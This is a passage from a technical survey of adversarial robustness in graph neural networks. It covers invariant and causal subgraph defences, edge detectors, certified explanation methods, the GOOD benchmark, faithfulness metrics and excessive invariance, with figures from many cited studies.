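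The filter may also matter less than the design suggests. GJDNet doesn't apply it to nodes with few neighbours, and the best setting on Cora applied it only to papers with at least seven neighbours. The average Cora paper has about four, so the filter probably skips most of them. In an ablation with 5% of edges changed, removing the filter lowered performance by 2 points on Cora and by 8 on Wisconsin, a graph in which linked nodes differ.

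With the same budget, between 46% and 78% of attacked test nodes fell outside every sphere, depending on the graph. This measure does not count the clean nodes that also fall outside, so it cannot show how useful the rejection rule would be in practice.

GJDNet shares some vocabulary with causal methods, such as "separating the hidden factors behind a graph", but it does not use invariance in the defined sense. It has no environments, and its training does not test whether any of the three vectors has a stable relation to the label. Its theoretical bound is also weak, because it gives no limit for a given perturbation budget. The bound limits the change in a node's representation by a sum of three terms, but two of these measure how far the attack has already moved the routing weights and the earlier representations.

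The other two attacks, Nettack and random edge changes, were not adaptive. In the example above, a false neighbour with a similarity of 0.1 would pass the filter. An adaptive attacker could look for neighbours that pass the filter but still differ enough to mislead the classifier.

### Detecting adversarial edges

Li et al. take almost the opposite approach to invariant learning. An invariant model should predict in the same way on clean and attacked graphs, whereas their method, GOOD-AT, trains detectors to tell the two apart. They regard the edges that an attack adds as out of distribution, meaning that they come from a different source than the graph's own edges. GOOD-AT has four steps:

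1. Train a GCN on the clean graph and freeze its weights.
2. Attack the graph several times with PGD, which produces different false edges each time.
3. For each attacked graph, train a small network to distinguish the false edges from the original ones. For each edge, it receives the raw attributes of both end nodes and the GCN's representations of them.
4. At test time, delete every edge that at least one detector flags, then run the GCN on the remaining graph.

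The method assumes that future attackers will add edges similar to those that PGD adds during training. It cannot restore edges that an attacker has deleted, and Li et al. did not consider changes to attributes.

Unlike the developers of CASR and GJDNet, Li et al. designed adaptive attacks against their own defence. Both attackers had full access to the trained detectors. The first ran PGD as usual but discarded any edge that a detector would flag and drew another instead. The second added the detectors' output to the attack's loss as a penalty. On Cora, with a budget of 15% of the edges, the results were:

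| Model and attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Undefended GCN, ordinary PGD | 66.4% |
| GOOD-AT, ordinary PGD | 81.6% |
| GOOD-AT, PGD with a penalty for detectable edges | 78.6% |
| GOOD-AT, PGD without detectable edges | 76.5% |

This is good evidence that the defence does not collapse once the attacker knows about it. Exactly how much an adaptive attack weakens it is less certain. In a separate test of GOOD-AT under ordinary PGD with the same budget, the best version, which used 20 detectors, scored only 76.8%. Differences in set-up may therefore affect the score as much as the attacker's knowledge of the detectors does.

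To explain this result, Li et al. conjecture that the more an edge differs from the graph's own edges, the more damage it does, but the easier it is to detect. If so, an attacker would have to make the attack much weaker to evade an ideal detector. In support, they found that edges chosen to evade the detectors did little harm even to an undefended GCN.

A second experiment, on poisoning, supports the same conclusion. Metattack places nearly all its changes next to training nodes. On Cora, at most 2.2% of its edges joined two test nodes, compared with 81% of the graph's own edges. Li et al. use this in a different defence, which learns from test nodes with provisional labels from a network that ignores edges. When they forced Metattack to spread its changes evenly to get around this defence, it lowered an undefended GCN's accuracy to 66.8% with a budget of 20%, compared with 60.3% for the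 original attack.

Both findings concern modified versions of existing attacks, and a better attack might avoid the trade-off. The first adaptive attack, for instance, optimises its edges before checking which the detectors would flag, so it never searches for the most harmful combination of undetectable edges. Any detector is also limited in what it can learn from individual edges, because a false edge could look just like a genuine one. In the five-paper example, the genuine citation between C and D joined papers with opposite scores, as a false edge might.

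*GPromptShield*, by Song, Li and colleagues, later applied the same detectors to graph prompts. A graph prompt is a learned vector added to node attributes so that a frozen, pre-trained GNN can handle a new task. GPromptShield gives a special prompt to the nodes at either end of a flagged edge, rather than deleting the edge at this stage, and gives further prompts to nodes that have few neighbours or differ from their neighbours. One of its losses pulls the representations of such nodes towards the distribution of the others. This makes the classifier's inputs more alike but does not require a stable relation between inputs and labels, so GPromptShield does not use invariance in the defined sense either.

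With five labelled papers per class on Cora and 25% of the edges changed by Metattack, this version scored 62.5%, against 43.2% for the best existing prompt. The detectors contributed little to the gain. Removing their prompt lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 3.8 points in seven of eight settings and raised it in the eighth. A second version, which does not use the detectors, scored 68.3%. It relies on provisional labels from a network that ignores edges, much like Li et al.'s defence against poisoning.

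Song and colleagues also report tests under "adaptive attacks", but the altered graphs came from attacks designed to defeat four other defences, including Jaccard-GCN and GNNGuard. No attacker took GPromptShield's prompts or detectors into account. On these graphs, the first version scored 46% to 57% and the second 63% to 66% with the stronger of two forms of pre-training.

GPromptShield's theorem is that some set of prompts can make the output on an attacked graph equal to the output on the clean one. The proof is for a linear model and inverts a matrix with one row per node and one column per prompt. This matrix can be inverted only if there are as many prompts as nodes. Cora would need 2,485 prompts, but GPromptShield uses a handful.

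### Misleading the selector

All these defences use the attacked graph to compute which edges or subgraphs to select. Suppose a selector keeps the five edges with the highest scores, and these are the causal edges. An attacker who adds five edges with higher scores displaces all five causal edges from the selection without deleting any from the graph.

Edge detectors have a similar weakness. GOOD-AT computes its node representations on the attacked graph, so an added edge can change how the detectors classify genuine edges nearby. An attacker could try to get those genuine edges deleted, which is easier because GOOD-AT deletes an edge if even one detector flags it. If each of 20 detectors independently flagged a random 1% of the genuine edges, GOOD-AT would delete 18% of them. False alarms do not seem to be a problem on clean graphs, since accuracy on Cora rose slightly as the number of detectors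 grew from 5 to 20, but neither of Li et al.'s adaptive attacks was designed to cause them.

Training can leave a selector vulnerable before any attack. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) warns that training a selector and a predictor together can create spurious correlations even in clean data. Suppose every molecule contains both a ring and a chain, neither of which is related to toxicity. A selector that receives the whole molecule could pick the ring whenever the molecule appears toxic and the chain whenever it appears harmless. The predictor would then learn that rings indicate toxicity, and its predictions would be as accurate as the selector's judgments.

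The selected subgraph would then only encode the selector's own prediction. DIR, the method of Wu and colleagues, might not detect this, because it swaps the rest of the graph after selection, and each ring would still be paired with the toxic label. An attacker who misled the selector would reverse the prediction, and the classifier would provide no independent check.

The direct evidence on attacks comes from explainers. *Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations* (2021) found that GNNExplainer, a widely used explainer, could help detect the edges an attacker had added, since those edges often drive the wrong prediction. *GISExplainer* (2024) used explanations in the same way on ten target nodes from citation networks attacked with Nettack and another standard attack. Removing the edges its explanations exposed improved the predictions.

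But neither of those attacks was designed to hide from an explainer. The 2021 study also introduced GEAttack, which aims both to change a model's prediction and to hide the harmful edges from an explainer. These aims conflict, because the edges that most change a prediction are also the ones an explainer should find. GEAttack nonetheless achieved both. This weakens the idea that harmful edges must be detectable, at least by an explainer.

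Later attacks change the explanation but leave the prediction correct, so nothing appears wrong. The attacker in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* knows which loss the explainer minimises, but not its internal parameters or how it was trained. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* gives the attacker full access and uses gradients to find the edges to change. Both kinds of attack succeeded with small changes to the graph.

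These studies attack explainers that analyse an already trained model, so their results apply to CASR and DIR only by analogy. A selector trained on many edited graphs, as in CASR, may be harder to mislead than an explainer that has never encountered an attack. But misleading a selector could do more harm, because the classifier receives only the selected subgraph, whereas a wrong explanation of an ordinary GNN does not affect its prediction. A direct test would be to attack CASR's encoder to change its rationale, then measure label accuracy and the overlap with the original rationale.

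### Certified selection

XGNNCert, the voting defence from *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks*, limits how much any one edge can affect the selection. A fixed rule assigns every possible pair of nodes to one of, say, 70 groups. Each group produces one subgraph, which contains the group's real edges plus all possible edges, real or not, from 30% of the other groups. This second part is the same whatever edges the graph has, so an attacker who changes one edge affects only one of the 70 subgraphs.

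The guarantee comes from counting votes. If 50 subgraphs vote for the correct label and 20 for another, 14 changed edges can at worst move 14 votes, which leaves the correct label ahead by 36 to 34. The votes for each explanatory edge are counted in the same way. Without the filler edges, the groups are too sparse to explain, and the share of correct edges in the explanations fell from 73% to 5% on synthetic graphs whose true explanation is a house-shaped pattern of five edges.

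On those graphs, XGNNCert guaranteed that at least two of the five true edges would stay in the explanation when an attacker changed 6.2 edges on average. When the attack from *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* changed two edges outside the explanation, it replaced between 48% and 84% of the explanatory edges selected by V-InfoR, an earlier defence without a guarantee, but at most 7.4% of those selected by XGNNCert.

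XGNNCert's guarantee for explanations assumes that the attacker leaves the explanatory edges in place, because deleting them would be easy to notice. Without this assumption, an attacker who could change any six edges could delete all five edges of the house, and no explainer could then select them. The certificate therefore supports the fourth premise only where the second premise, that attacks leave the causal feature intact, holds.

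A guarantee of two edges out of five would also be too weak for a classifier that receives only the selected subgraph, since the other three could be wrong. XGNNCert avoids this problem by taking its label from a separate vote, in which the classifier receives each subgraph in full. The voting scheme works with GSAT, which trains its selector and classifier together, as DIR does. With 70 subgraphs and no attack, the share of correct edges on the house graphs fell from 74% to 67%. To protect a defence such as CASR, researchers would also have to certify the step from the selected subgraph to the label.

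The time and memory required would limit this approach to small graphs. XGNNCert runs the explainer once for each subgraph and has to store the filler edges. On a graph the size of Cora, with 5,069 real edges, 70 subgraphs would contain about 65 million filler edges in total.

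## Tests of whether a graph model relies on invariant or spurious features

A defence that selects a causal subgraph works only if it selects the right one. High accuracy on data like the training data does not show this, because a model that relies on a spurious feature can be as accurate there as one that relies on the cause. To tell the two apart, researchers either build datasets on which their predictions would differ or alter one part of a graph and measure how the prediction changes.

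### Planted motifs

It is easiest to test whether a model relies on invariant or spurious features with artificial graphs, because their designer knows the causal subgraph. A program attaches a motif (a small fixed pattern of nodes and edges) to a larger base graph. The motif alone determines the label, but in the training data each motif usually appears with a particular base.

Suppose the motif is either a house (a square with a triangular roof) or a ring of five nodes, and the base is either a ladder or a tree. In training, 90% of houses are on ladders and 90% of rings are on trees. The test data reverse this, so that only 10% of houses are on ladders and 10% of rings are on trees. Four models would have these accuracies:

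| What the model does | Training correlation (90%) | No correlation (50%) | Reversed correlation (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the motif | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recognises only the base | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Recognises the motif in 70% of graphs and otherwise uses the base | 97% | 85% | 73% |
| Counts triangles | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The reversal exposes both the model that uses only the base and the mixed model, whose accuracy falls from 0.97 (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9) to 0.73 (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1).

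A test that varies the mix of bases does not expose a model that classifies graphs by counting triangles. Ladders, trees and rings contain no triangles, so a triangle anywhere in the graph identifies a house. But an attacker could add one edge that closes a triangle in the base, and the model would then mistake a ring for a house, although the ring is intact. A model can therefore pass the test with a feature that is invariant across all the test's environments and still be easy to attack.

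Graphs in which a motif determines the label exactly are also an easier case than the molecules, where the functional group left some uncertainty that the scaffold could reduce. Halder and colleagues tested RIG on four synthetic and seven real-world datasets, including graphs with two motifs that each match the label only part of the time. They report that RIG generalised well, but accuracy on shifted data alone does not show that it separated the causal part of each graph from the rest.

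### Covariate and concept shifts in GOOD

*GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark of tests of this kind, with 11 datasets and 51 ways of splitting them. It tests covariate shifts, which change only the inputs, separately from concept shifts, which change the relation between inputs and labels.

Each graph in the GOOD-Motif dataset has one of three motifs attached to one of five bases. *Score-based Conditional Out-of-Distribution Augmentation for Graph Covariate Shift* (2024) describes a covariate version in which the training graphs have wheels, trees and ladders as bases, and the test graphs have paths. In the concept version, the training and test graphs have the same bases, but the correlation between base and label changes.

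Only the concept version tests for reliance on a spurious feature. In the covariate version, the base does not predict the label even in training, so a model gains nothing by using it. A model that fails on paths may simply have trouble recognising a motif attached to an unfamiliar base. That weakness matters for attacks, which also create unfamiliar graphs, but it is different from relying on a spurious feature. The two versions do not separate these problems perfectly, since Gui and colleagues note that a concept shift of this kind always changes the inputs to some extent as well.

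This table gives some of their results. The figures are accuracies, except for GOOD-HIV, where they measure how often a model ranks a molecule that inhibits HIV above one that does not. The environment in GOOD-HIV is the number of atoms.

| Dataset and shift | Ordinary training, no shift | Ordinary training, shifted | IRM, shifted | VREx, shifted | DIR, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD-Motif, covariate | 92.6% | 68.7% | 70.7% | 71.5% | 61.5% |
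| GOOD-Motif, concept | 92.0% | 81.4% | 80.7% | 81.6% | 72.1% |
| Coloured digits, concept | 90.0% | 42.9% | 42.8% | 43.3% | 22.7% |
| GOOD-HIV, covariate | 83.7% | 59.9% | 59.0% | 58.5% | 57.1% |
| GOOD-HIV, concept | 88.1% | 63.3% | 59.9% | 60.2% | 72.6% |

Invariant learning usually made little difference. IRM had the best score in 3 of the 34 shifted tests and VREx in 7. VREx led by 2.8 points on GOOD-Motif under covariate shift, but the standard deviation of its score was 6.7 points. DIR, which looks for a causal subgraph, did worse than ordinary training on both versions of GOOD-Motif but gained 9 points on GOOD-HIV under concept shift.

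A model can also score well because of how its developers selected the final version. GOOD selects each model's final version using shifted validation data. On GOOD-HIV under concept shift, ordinary training scored 63.3% with this procedure and 44.8% when the final version was selected using unshifted data. This 18.5-point gain is about twice the largest improvement over ordinary training in the table, but a defender who has no examples of a future attack cannot obtain it.

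On real data, it is less certain which features are spurious. Gui and colleagues assume, for example, that a molecule's size should not determine whether it inhibits HIV. If size does matter, a model that ignores it is missing part of the cause. *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023) argues that GOOD's shifts can be implemented properly only in synthetic graphs or by adding artificial features to real ones.

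### Why invariant learning fails on single nodes

GOOD's node tasks provided much of the evidence for *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs*, the 2024 study in which Wang and colleagues analysed IRMv1 and VREx. As described earlier, IRMv1 can reject a model that uses only the invariant attribute $X_1$, if the model applies *s* rounds of message passing and the label depends on a different number, *k*. The reason lies in the derivative of the model's loss with respect to IRMv1's extra multiplier, which is

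$$2\theta\Big( \theta\,\|\tilde{A}^s X_1\|^2 - (\tilde{A}^k X_1) \cdot (\tilde{A}^s X_1) \Big)$$

IRMv1 requires this derivative to be zero in every environment. Suppose *k* = 1 and *s* = 2, one environment is a pair of linked nodes, and the other is a chain of three nodes. In both, $X_1$ is 1 at one end and 0 elsewhere. The derivative is zero at θ = 1 for the pair and at θ = 1.09 for the chain, so any non-zero θ incurs a penalty in at least one environment.

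The experiments support this analysis. Across six splits with concept shift, average accuracy was 59.6% for ordinary training, 59.5% for IRM and 59.8% for VREx. CIA, which aligns nodes of the same class across environments, reached 60.9%, and CIA-LRA, the version that needs no environment labels, reached 63.0%. The largest gain was on GOOD-CBAS, a base graph with 80 attached houses in which node colours correlate with the labels. With a GCN, accuracy rose from 82.1% with ordinary training to 94.5% with CIA-LRA. Wang and colleagues replaced EERM's variance penalty with CIA's alignment, which raised accuracy from 47.3% to 57.3% on a version of Cora split by degree.

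To find out what the models had learned, they built a four-class graph in which each node has two invariant and two spurious attributes, so that they could measure separately how much of each kind remained in the representations. CIA removed most of the spurious part. But when they gave the alignment a large weight, the invariant part collapsed too, and after about 50 passes through the data, accuracy fell to 25%, the same as random guessing. This model would still have scored well on a test that measured only the spurious part.

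CIA-LRA avoided the collapse by aligning only nodes a few steps apart. It gives most weight to pairs that have a similar share of neighbours from their own class but different neighbours from other classes. Its average accuracy on this dataset was still only 39.1%, compared with 33.6% for ordinary training.

### Shortcuts in graphs that link unlike nodes

In telephone networks, scammers mostly call legitimate users, so linked nodes often have different labels. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inductive Subgraphs as Shortcuts* that recurring local patterns mislead GNNs on such graphs. They took four synthetic graphs with planted motifs and gradually relabelled nodes so that more neighbours had different labels. In Tree-Cycles, a tree with attached rings, the share of edges between nodes with different labels rose from 10% to 50%, and the accuracy of a GCN fell from 98.8% to 54.5%.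 Across the four graphs, three types of GNN lost an average of 35% to 42% of their original accuracy. An explainer tool showed that the GCN still picked out the ring around a node but predicted the wrong label from it.

This result has a simpler explanation than a shortcut. All nodes within a base or motif have identical attributes, so a model can classify them only by their position in the graph. Relabelling breaks the link between position and label, and can give different labels to nodes with identical surroundings. No GNN could then classify all of these nodes correctly. A better test would add a second pattern that determines the new labels, then check whether the model ignores it in favour of the ring.

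The paper's method, CD-GNN, is designed to separate shortcut subgraphs from causal ones. It outperformed existing methods for this type of graph on real data, which makes it useful for classification. But the separation cannot be checked on real data because the causal subgraphs are unknown.

### Comparing the selected subgraph with the known answer

When the motif is known, researchers can count how many of its edges a method selects. Yao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this on GOOD-Motif in *Pruning Spurious Subgraphs for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They ranked edges by each method's scores and kept one and a half times as many as the motif contains, so at least a third of the kept edges had to be spurious. Their method, PrunE, retained more of the motif's edges than CIGA, GSAT or another subgraph-selection method, AIA. When they reduced the number of kept edges from five times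 the motif's size to one and a half times, PrunE lost many spurious edges but almost none of the motif's.

PrunE adds two penalties to ordinary training instead of trying to identify the causal subgraph directly. One keeps the average edge weight near a chosen value, such as 0.75, which forces the model to discard some edges. The other pushes the weights of the lowest-ranked edges towards zero. The edges that help prediction most should remain.

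This works well on several datasets, and PrunE beat the next-best method by as much as 24%. By contrast, on GOOD-Motif with new bases, CIGA matched ordinary training at 68.7% and GSAT scored only 60.4%. But PrunE relies on the assumption that most spurious edges are only weakly related to the label. In the molecule example, the scaffold predicts toxicity better than the functional group does, so pruning the less informative part would remove the functional group, which is the actual cause.

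A mismatch between the selected edges and the motif can also mislead when an explainer selects the edges after training. *When Graph Neural Network Meets Causality* (2023) treats a known invariant part as an approximation to the correct explanation only if the GNN is well trained. If the model relies on the base, an explainer that highlights the base correctly identifies what the model uses.

The opposite error, selecting the right subgraph but still using information from the rest of the graph, is more serious for a defence. In the five-paper graph, a selector might keep papers A, B and C but pass on their values after one round of message passing. C's value would then include D's score, although D was not selected. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable and Domain Invariant GNNs*, prove that a model with a perfect selector is not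 invariant if changes outside the selected subgraph can alter its output.

### Swapping, deleting and measuring faithfulness

To detect such leaks, researchers hold the selected subgraph *R* fixed and change everything else. If the output stays the same, *R* is sufficient. (In invariant learning, by contrast, a sufficient feature is one that keeps the available information about the label.) They can also change *R* and leave the rest alone. If the output changes, *R* is necessary. Azzolin and colleagues define both through the average change in output:

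$$\text{Suf}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_R}\big[d(G, G')\big], \qquad \text{Nec}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_C}\big[d(G, G')\big]$$

Here *d* measures how far the output on the altered graph *G*′ is from the original output, $p_R$ generates graphs that keep *R*, and $p_C$ generates graphs that keep the rest. They convert Suf and Nec to scores between 0 and 1, exp(−Suf) and 1 − exp(−Nec), so that higher is better, and call their harmonic mean faithfulness. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a faithfulness of only 0.18.

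The choice of changes affects the result. Azzolin and colleagues compared CIGA, GSAT and LECI, another invariant method, on a variant of GOOD-Motif. In one test they swapped the unselected part with that of another graph and removed random edges from it, and in the other they only deleted edges. The sufficiency scores, as percentages, were:

| Method | Swap, unshifted graphs | Deletion, unshifted graphs | Swap, shifted graphs | Deletion, shifted graphs |
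|---|---|---|---|---|
| LECI | 81 | 82 | 83 | 88 |
| GSAT | 78 | 84 | 76 | 79 |
| CIGA | 65 | 73 | 85 | 86 |

CIGA came last on unshifted graphs but first in the swap test on shifted ones, where its accuracy was just 46%. It could do well in the test despite many wrong predictions because the test measures only whether predictions stay the same. A model can even get perfect sufficiency by always giving the same answer, or by selecting the whole graph so that there is nothing left to swap.

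A swap can also understate how much a model depends on a feature. In the example with houses and rings, suppose the model recognises only the base. If the replacement base comes from a random training graph, the prediction changes in only 50% of cases, because the new base is of the same type half the time. If it comes from a graph with the same label, the prediction changes in only 18% of cases. To measure reliance fully, the tester has to choose a base of the opposite type.

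Testing necessity should catch the model that always gives the same answer, but common measures of necessity don't penalise explanations padded with irrelevant edges. Some delete the whole explanation, and others delete each of its edges with a fixed probability, such as 30%, so the one edge that matters is as likely to be deleted from a padded explanation as from a short one. Azzolin and colleagues instead delete a fixed number of edges. With one deletion, the chance of deleting the important edge is 1 in 2 for a two-edge explanation and 1 in 10 for a ten-edge one. When they expanded GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, the old measure rose slightly, from 18 to 21, while the new one fell from 54 to 34.

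Low faithfulness does not always mean an explanation is bad. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that, on some tasks, the smallest subgraph that justifies a prediction can have a faithfulness of zero. For example, if a graph is positive when it contains at least one red node, one red node justifies the label. But if the graph contains two, removing either leaves the prediction unchanged, so neither is necessary on its own.

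### What faithfulness tests found

*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) tested networks that produce a prediction and an explanation together, and found their faithfulness "far from perfect" even when they classified accurately. Azzolin and colleagues then tried to make several of these networks, and some invariant ones, more faithful by stopping unselected information from reaching the classifier. They set the weights of unselected edges to exactly zero, gave the classifier raw attributes instead of the selector's representations, merged only selected nodes in the read-out, and removed connections that let distant nodes exchange information directly.

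The table gives accuracy and faithfulness on shifted data for two of the methods. "All repairs" means every repair that applied to the method and dataset.

| Method | Motif accuracy | Motif faithfulness | Coloured-digit accuracy | Coloured-digit faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LECI | 85% | 58 | 26% | 48 |
| LECI, read-out repaired | 86% | 59 | 58% | 58 |
| LECI, all repairs | 79% | 55 | 75% | 61 |
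| CIGA | 46% | 38 | 23% | 36 |
| CIGA, all repairs | 47% | 39 | 23% | 50 |

LECI's accuracy on the digits nearly tripled, which suggests that leaked information had caused much of its poor performance. CIGA became more faithful on the same digits but no more accurate. Following the selected subgraph closely doesn't improve a model's accuracy if the subgraph is wrong. On the motif data, the overlap between CIGA's selections and the true motif was only about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

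Azzolin and colleagues formalised this combination in a bound on how much the average probability of the correct label can change between unshifted and shifted data:

$$\Big| \mathbb{E}_{\text{unshifted}}\big[p(y \mid G)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{shifted}}\big[p(y \mid G)\big] \Big| \leq \mathbb{E}\big[ k_1 \lambda_{\text{edges}} + k_2 \lambda_{\text{attributes}} + \lambda_{\text{suf}} \big]$$

The terms $\lambda_{\text{edges}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{attributes}}$ measure how far the selection is from the true invariant subgraph, $\lambda_{\text{suf}}$ measures how much the output changes when the rest of the graph changes, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ describe the model's sensitivity. Across nine combinations of method and dataset, faithfulness and correct selection together had a correlation of −0.83 with the size of the change in output. This matches the theory, though nine points is a small sample.

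The same experiments cast doubt on two popular real datasets as tests, one of molecules and one of sentences represented as graphs. An ordinary GNN scored 69.7% on the molecules and 79.7% on the sentences, about the same as the invariant methods. The useful information is probably spread over most of each graph, so selecting a small part has no advantage.

*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) identified a worse failure. A self-explaining network can be as accurate as possible while its explanations have nothing to do with how it reaches its predictions. The selector described earlier, which picks a ring for toxic molecules and a chain for harmless ones, is a similar case. Most faithfulness measures can miss this failure. Such explanations arise naturally in training, but an attacker can also plant them to hide a model's use of a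 sensitive attribute. The paper proposes a new measure, which detected both kinds. Any test of an invariant defence that relies on the older measures therefore needs repeating.

### Correcting a model through its explanations

Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, use explanations to change what a model relies on. In their method, XIGL, a person marks which nodes should matter, and training penalises the model's sensitivity to the others:

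$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, \frac{\sum_j (1 - e_j)\, s_j^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

The mark $e_j$ is 1 for a relevant node and 0 for an irrelevant one, and $s_j$ measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in node $j$'s attributes. The fraction is the irrelevant nodes' share of the total squared sensitivity.

One test used random graphs, each with one of two motifs attached. In training, an added purple or cyan node also revealed the class, but the test graphs had no such node. With ordinary training, four types of GNN scored between 51% and 60%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With every training graph marked, they scored between 71% and 74%.

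Results varied widely across the five runs behind each average, with standard deviations of 18 to 21 points, so some runs probably learned the motif while others stayed near chance. The shortcut was also unusually strong, because its colour had an attribute value of 100, whereas ordinary colours had a value of 1. On digits with misleading colours, guidance raised accuracy for three of the four networks, with the largest gain from 0.2% to 33.4%, and slightly lowered it for the fourth.

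Marking every graph takes a lot of work, so XIGL can also select which graphs to send to the annotator. With less than a fifth of the training data marked, no selection method was best for every network, and random selection worked best for one network on both datasets.

XIGL's penalty could help against small changes to irrelevant nodes' attributes, but Younesian and colleagues did not attack their models. A model with low sensitivity at the original input could still respond strongly to a bigger change, such as a new edge.

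### Attacking each part with the same budget

For a defence, the most informative test would attack the causal and spurious parts separately, with the same perturbation budget. This would show which part an attacker can exploit, not just which part predicts the label under natural shifts. For example, the triangle counter passes every test that reverses the bases, but adding one edge to the base would make it fail on every ring.

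As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run this test on graphs. Behnam and Wang (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Causal Explanation via Neural Causal Models*, propose an explainer that looks for the causal subgraph, but leave its robustness to attack for future work. Two other studies restrict where or how an attacker may edit:

- *Revisiting Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (2022) confines a budgeted attack to the nodes that matter most to the model's prediction. It ranks nodes by their importance to the model, which may differ from their causal role.
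- *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) attacks networks trained to count small patterns, such as triangles. Some of its attacks allow only edits that preserve the count or the patterns themselves, and they still found graphs that the networks got wrong.

The counting study gives direct evidence that a model can fail even when the part of the graph that determines the answer is intact. But its networks had no invariant training, so the study cannot show whether such training would help.

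The closest match is an image test in *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, which used pictures made of shapes that determine the label and coloured blocks that merely correlate with it. The paper reports that an attacker could fool its causally trained model only by altering the shapes. A successful invariant defence on graphs should likewise force attackers to alter the features that determine the label, although attacks on a toy dataset are weak evidence of what would happen on larger ones.

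The same edit budget gives an attacker more options in a larger part of a graph. A five-node motif has 10 pairs of nodes and a 20-node base has 190, so three edits can be chosen in 120 ways in the motif and more than 1.1 million ways in the base. A fairer test would attach a causal motif and a spurious motif of the same size to a neutral base, then confine each attack to one motif. Edits that connect the two motifs would need a separate test.

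The attack should be adaptive, and it should also be run on a model deliberately trained to use the spurious motif. If editing the motif doesn't fool even this model, the attack is too weak to show anything. If the edits fool both this model and an ordinary GNN but have little effect on the invariant model, that would be strong evidence that invariant training removed a feature attackers could exploit.

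Errors caused by editing the causal motif are harder to interpret, because a single edit can change the correct label. Deleting the edge that a house's roof shares with its square leaves a ring of five nodes, so "ring" becomes the correct prediction.

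## Changes that should alter the answer: tests for excessive invariance

A model that still answered "house" after that deletion would be wrong, but most robustness tests would score the answer as correct because they compare the prediction on the edited graph with the original label.

A model is excessively invariant if it keeps its prediction after an edit that changes the correct answer. The extreme case is a model that answers "house" for every graph. No edit can change its prediction, so its accuracy on houses under attack is 100% at any perturbation budget. An ordinary accuracy test reveals the problem, because the model's accuracy on rings is zero. A model that classifies every unedited graph correctly but keeps its answer after any small edit is harder to catch.

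A test that keeps labels fixed after an edit can even penalise the correct model. Deleting one edge from a house can produce a graph identical to an unedited ring on the same base. A model that classifies both unedited graphs correctly must therefore change its prediction when the edge is deleted, and the test counts this as a successful attack.

### How the problem came to light in images

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied image classifiers that can be run in reverse. These networks turn an image into an equally long list of numbers, but only a few of them, one per class, determine the label. The researchers combined those few numbers from one image with the rest from another and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the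 first. This worked on handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, and a similar attack worked on an ordinary ResNet.

They attribute this to standard training, which rewards a network for using enough information to predict the label, but not for using everything relevant to it. In one test, they added to each training image of a digit a pixel whose position revealed the class. A ResNet made no errors on the training images, but its error rate was 73.8% on test images without the pixel. It had learned to rely on the pixel and ignore the digit. So excessive invariance to a causal feature and reliance on a spurious one can be the same fault, which supports the case for learning causal features.

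The changes in that study could be of any size. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found changes within the usual attack budgets that alter an input's correct label. Classifiers trained to resist small changes were more vulnerable to these than undefended classifiers.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Budgets measure the size of a change, which is a poor guide to whether the change alters the label. In the house example, deleting one edge changes the label, while adding ten edges to the base may not. A model that resists every change of up to ten edges will therefore keep the old label after the deletion, while a model that resists none may wrongly change its prediction when the edges are added. Tramèr and colleagues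 prove that finding a distance measure without this problem is as hard as solving the classification task, since a classifier could use such a measure to copy the label of the nearest example and always be right.

To measure the effect, they altered handwritten digits and asked 40 people to label them. After an automated attack changed a median of 25 pixels, at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a new label for 55 of 100 digits. On digits whose label had changed, an undefended network gave the new label 80% of the time, compared with 27% for a network trained against ℓ₂ attacks.

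A proof showed that, for 87% of test digits, one defence predicted the correct label and would keep that prediction under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1). On 100 automatically generated examples within that limit, the defence kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On 50 examples that one researcher drew by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed a fixed prediction even for images whose correct label could change within the limit.

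Tramèr and colleagues also describe a simple case in which robust training selects the wrong feature. The first feature is either 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign defines the true class. The second is either 1 or −1 and matches the class in 95% of the training data. An attacker who can move each feature by 0.99 can reverse the sign of the first but not the second. Scored against the original labels, a model that uses the first feature has 0% accuracy under attack, and a model that uses the second has 95%. But reversing the first feature also changes the true class, so the first model's predictions under attack are correct.

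If the budget lets an attacker alter the cause itself, a test that keeps the original labels penalises causal defences for using the cause and rewards models that use spurious features that are hard to alter.

The problem extends beyond simple digits to photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated from a small human study that about 10% of CIFAR-10 images attacked at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255 no longer fit their original label, so even people would score only about 90% on that test.

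### When a new edge changes the most probable class

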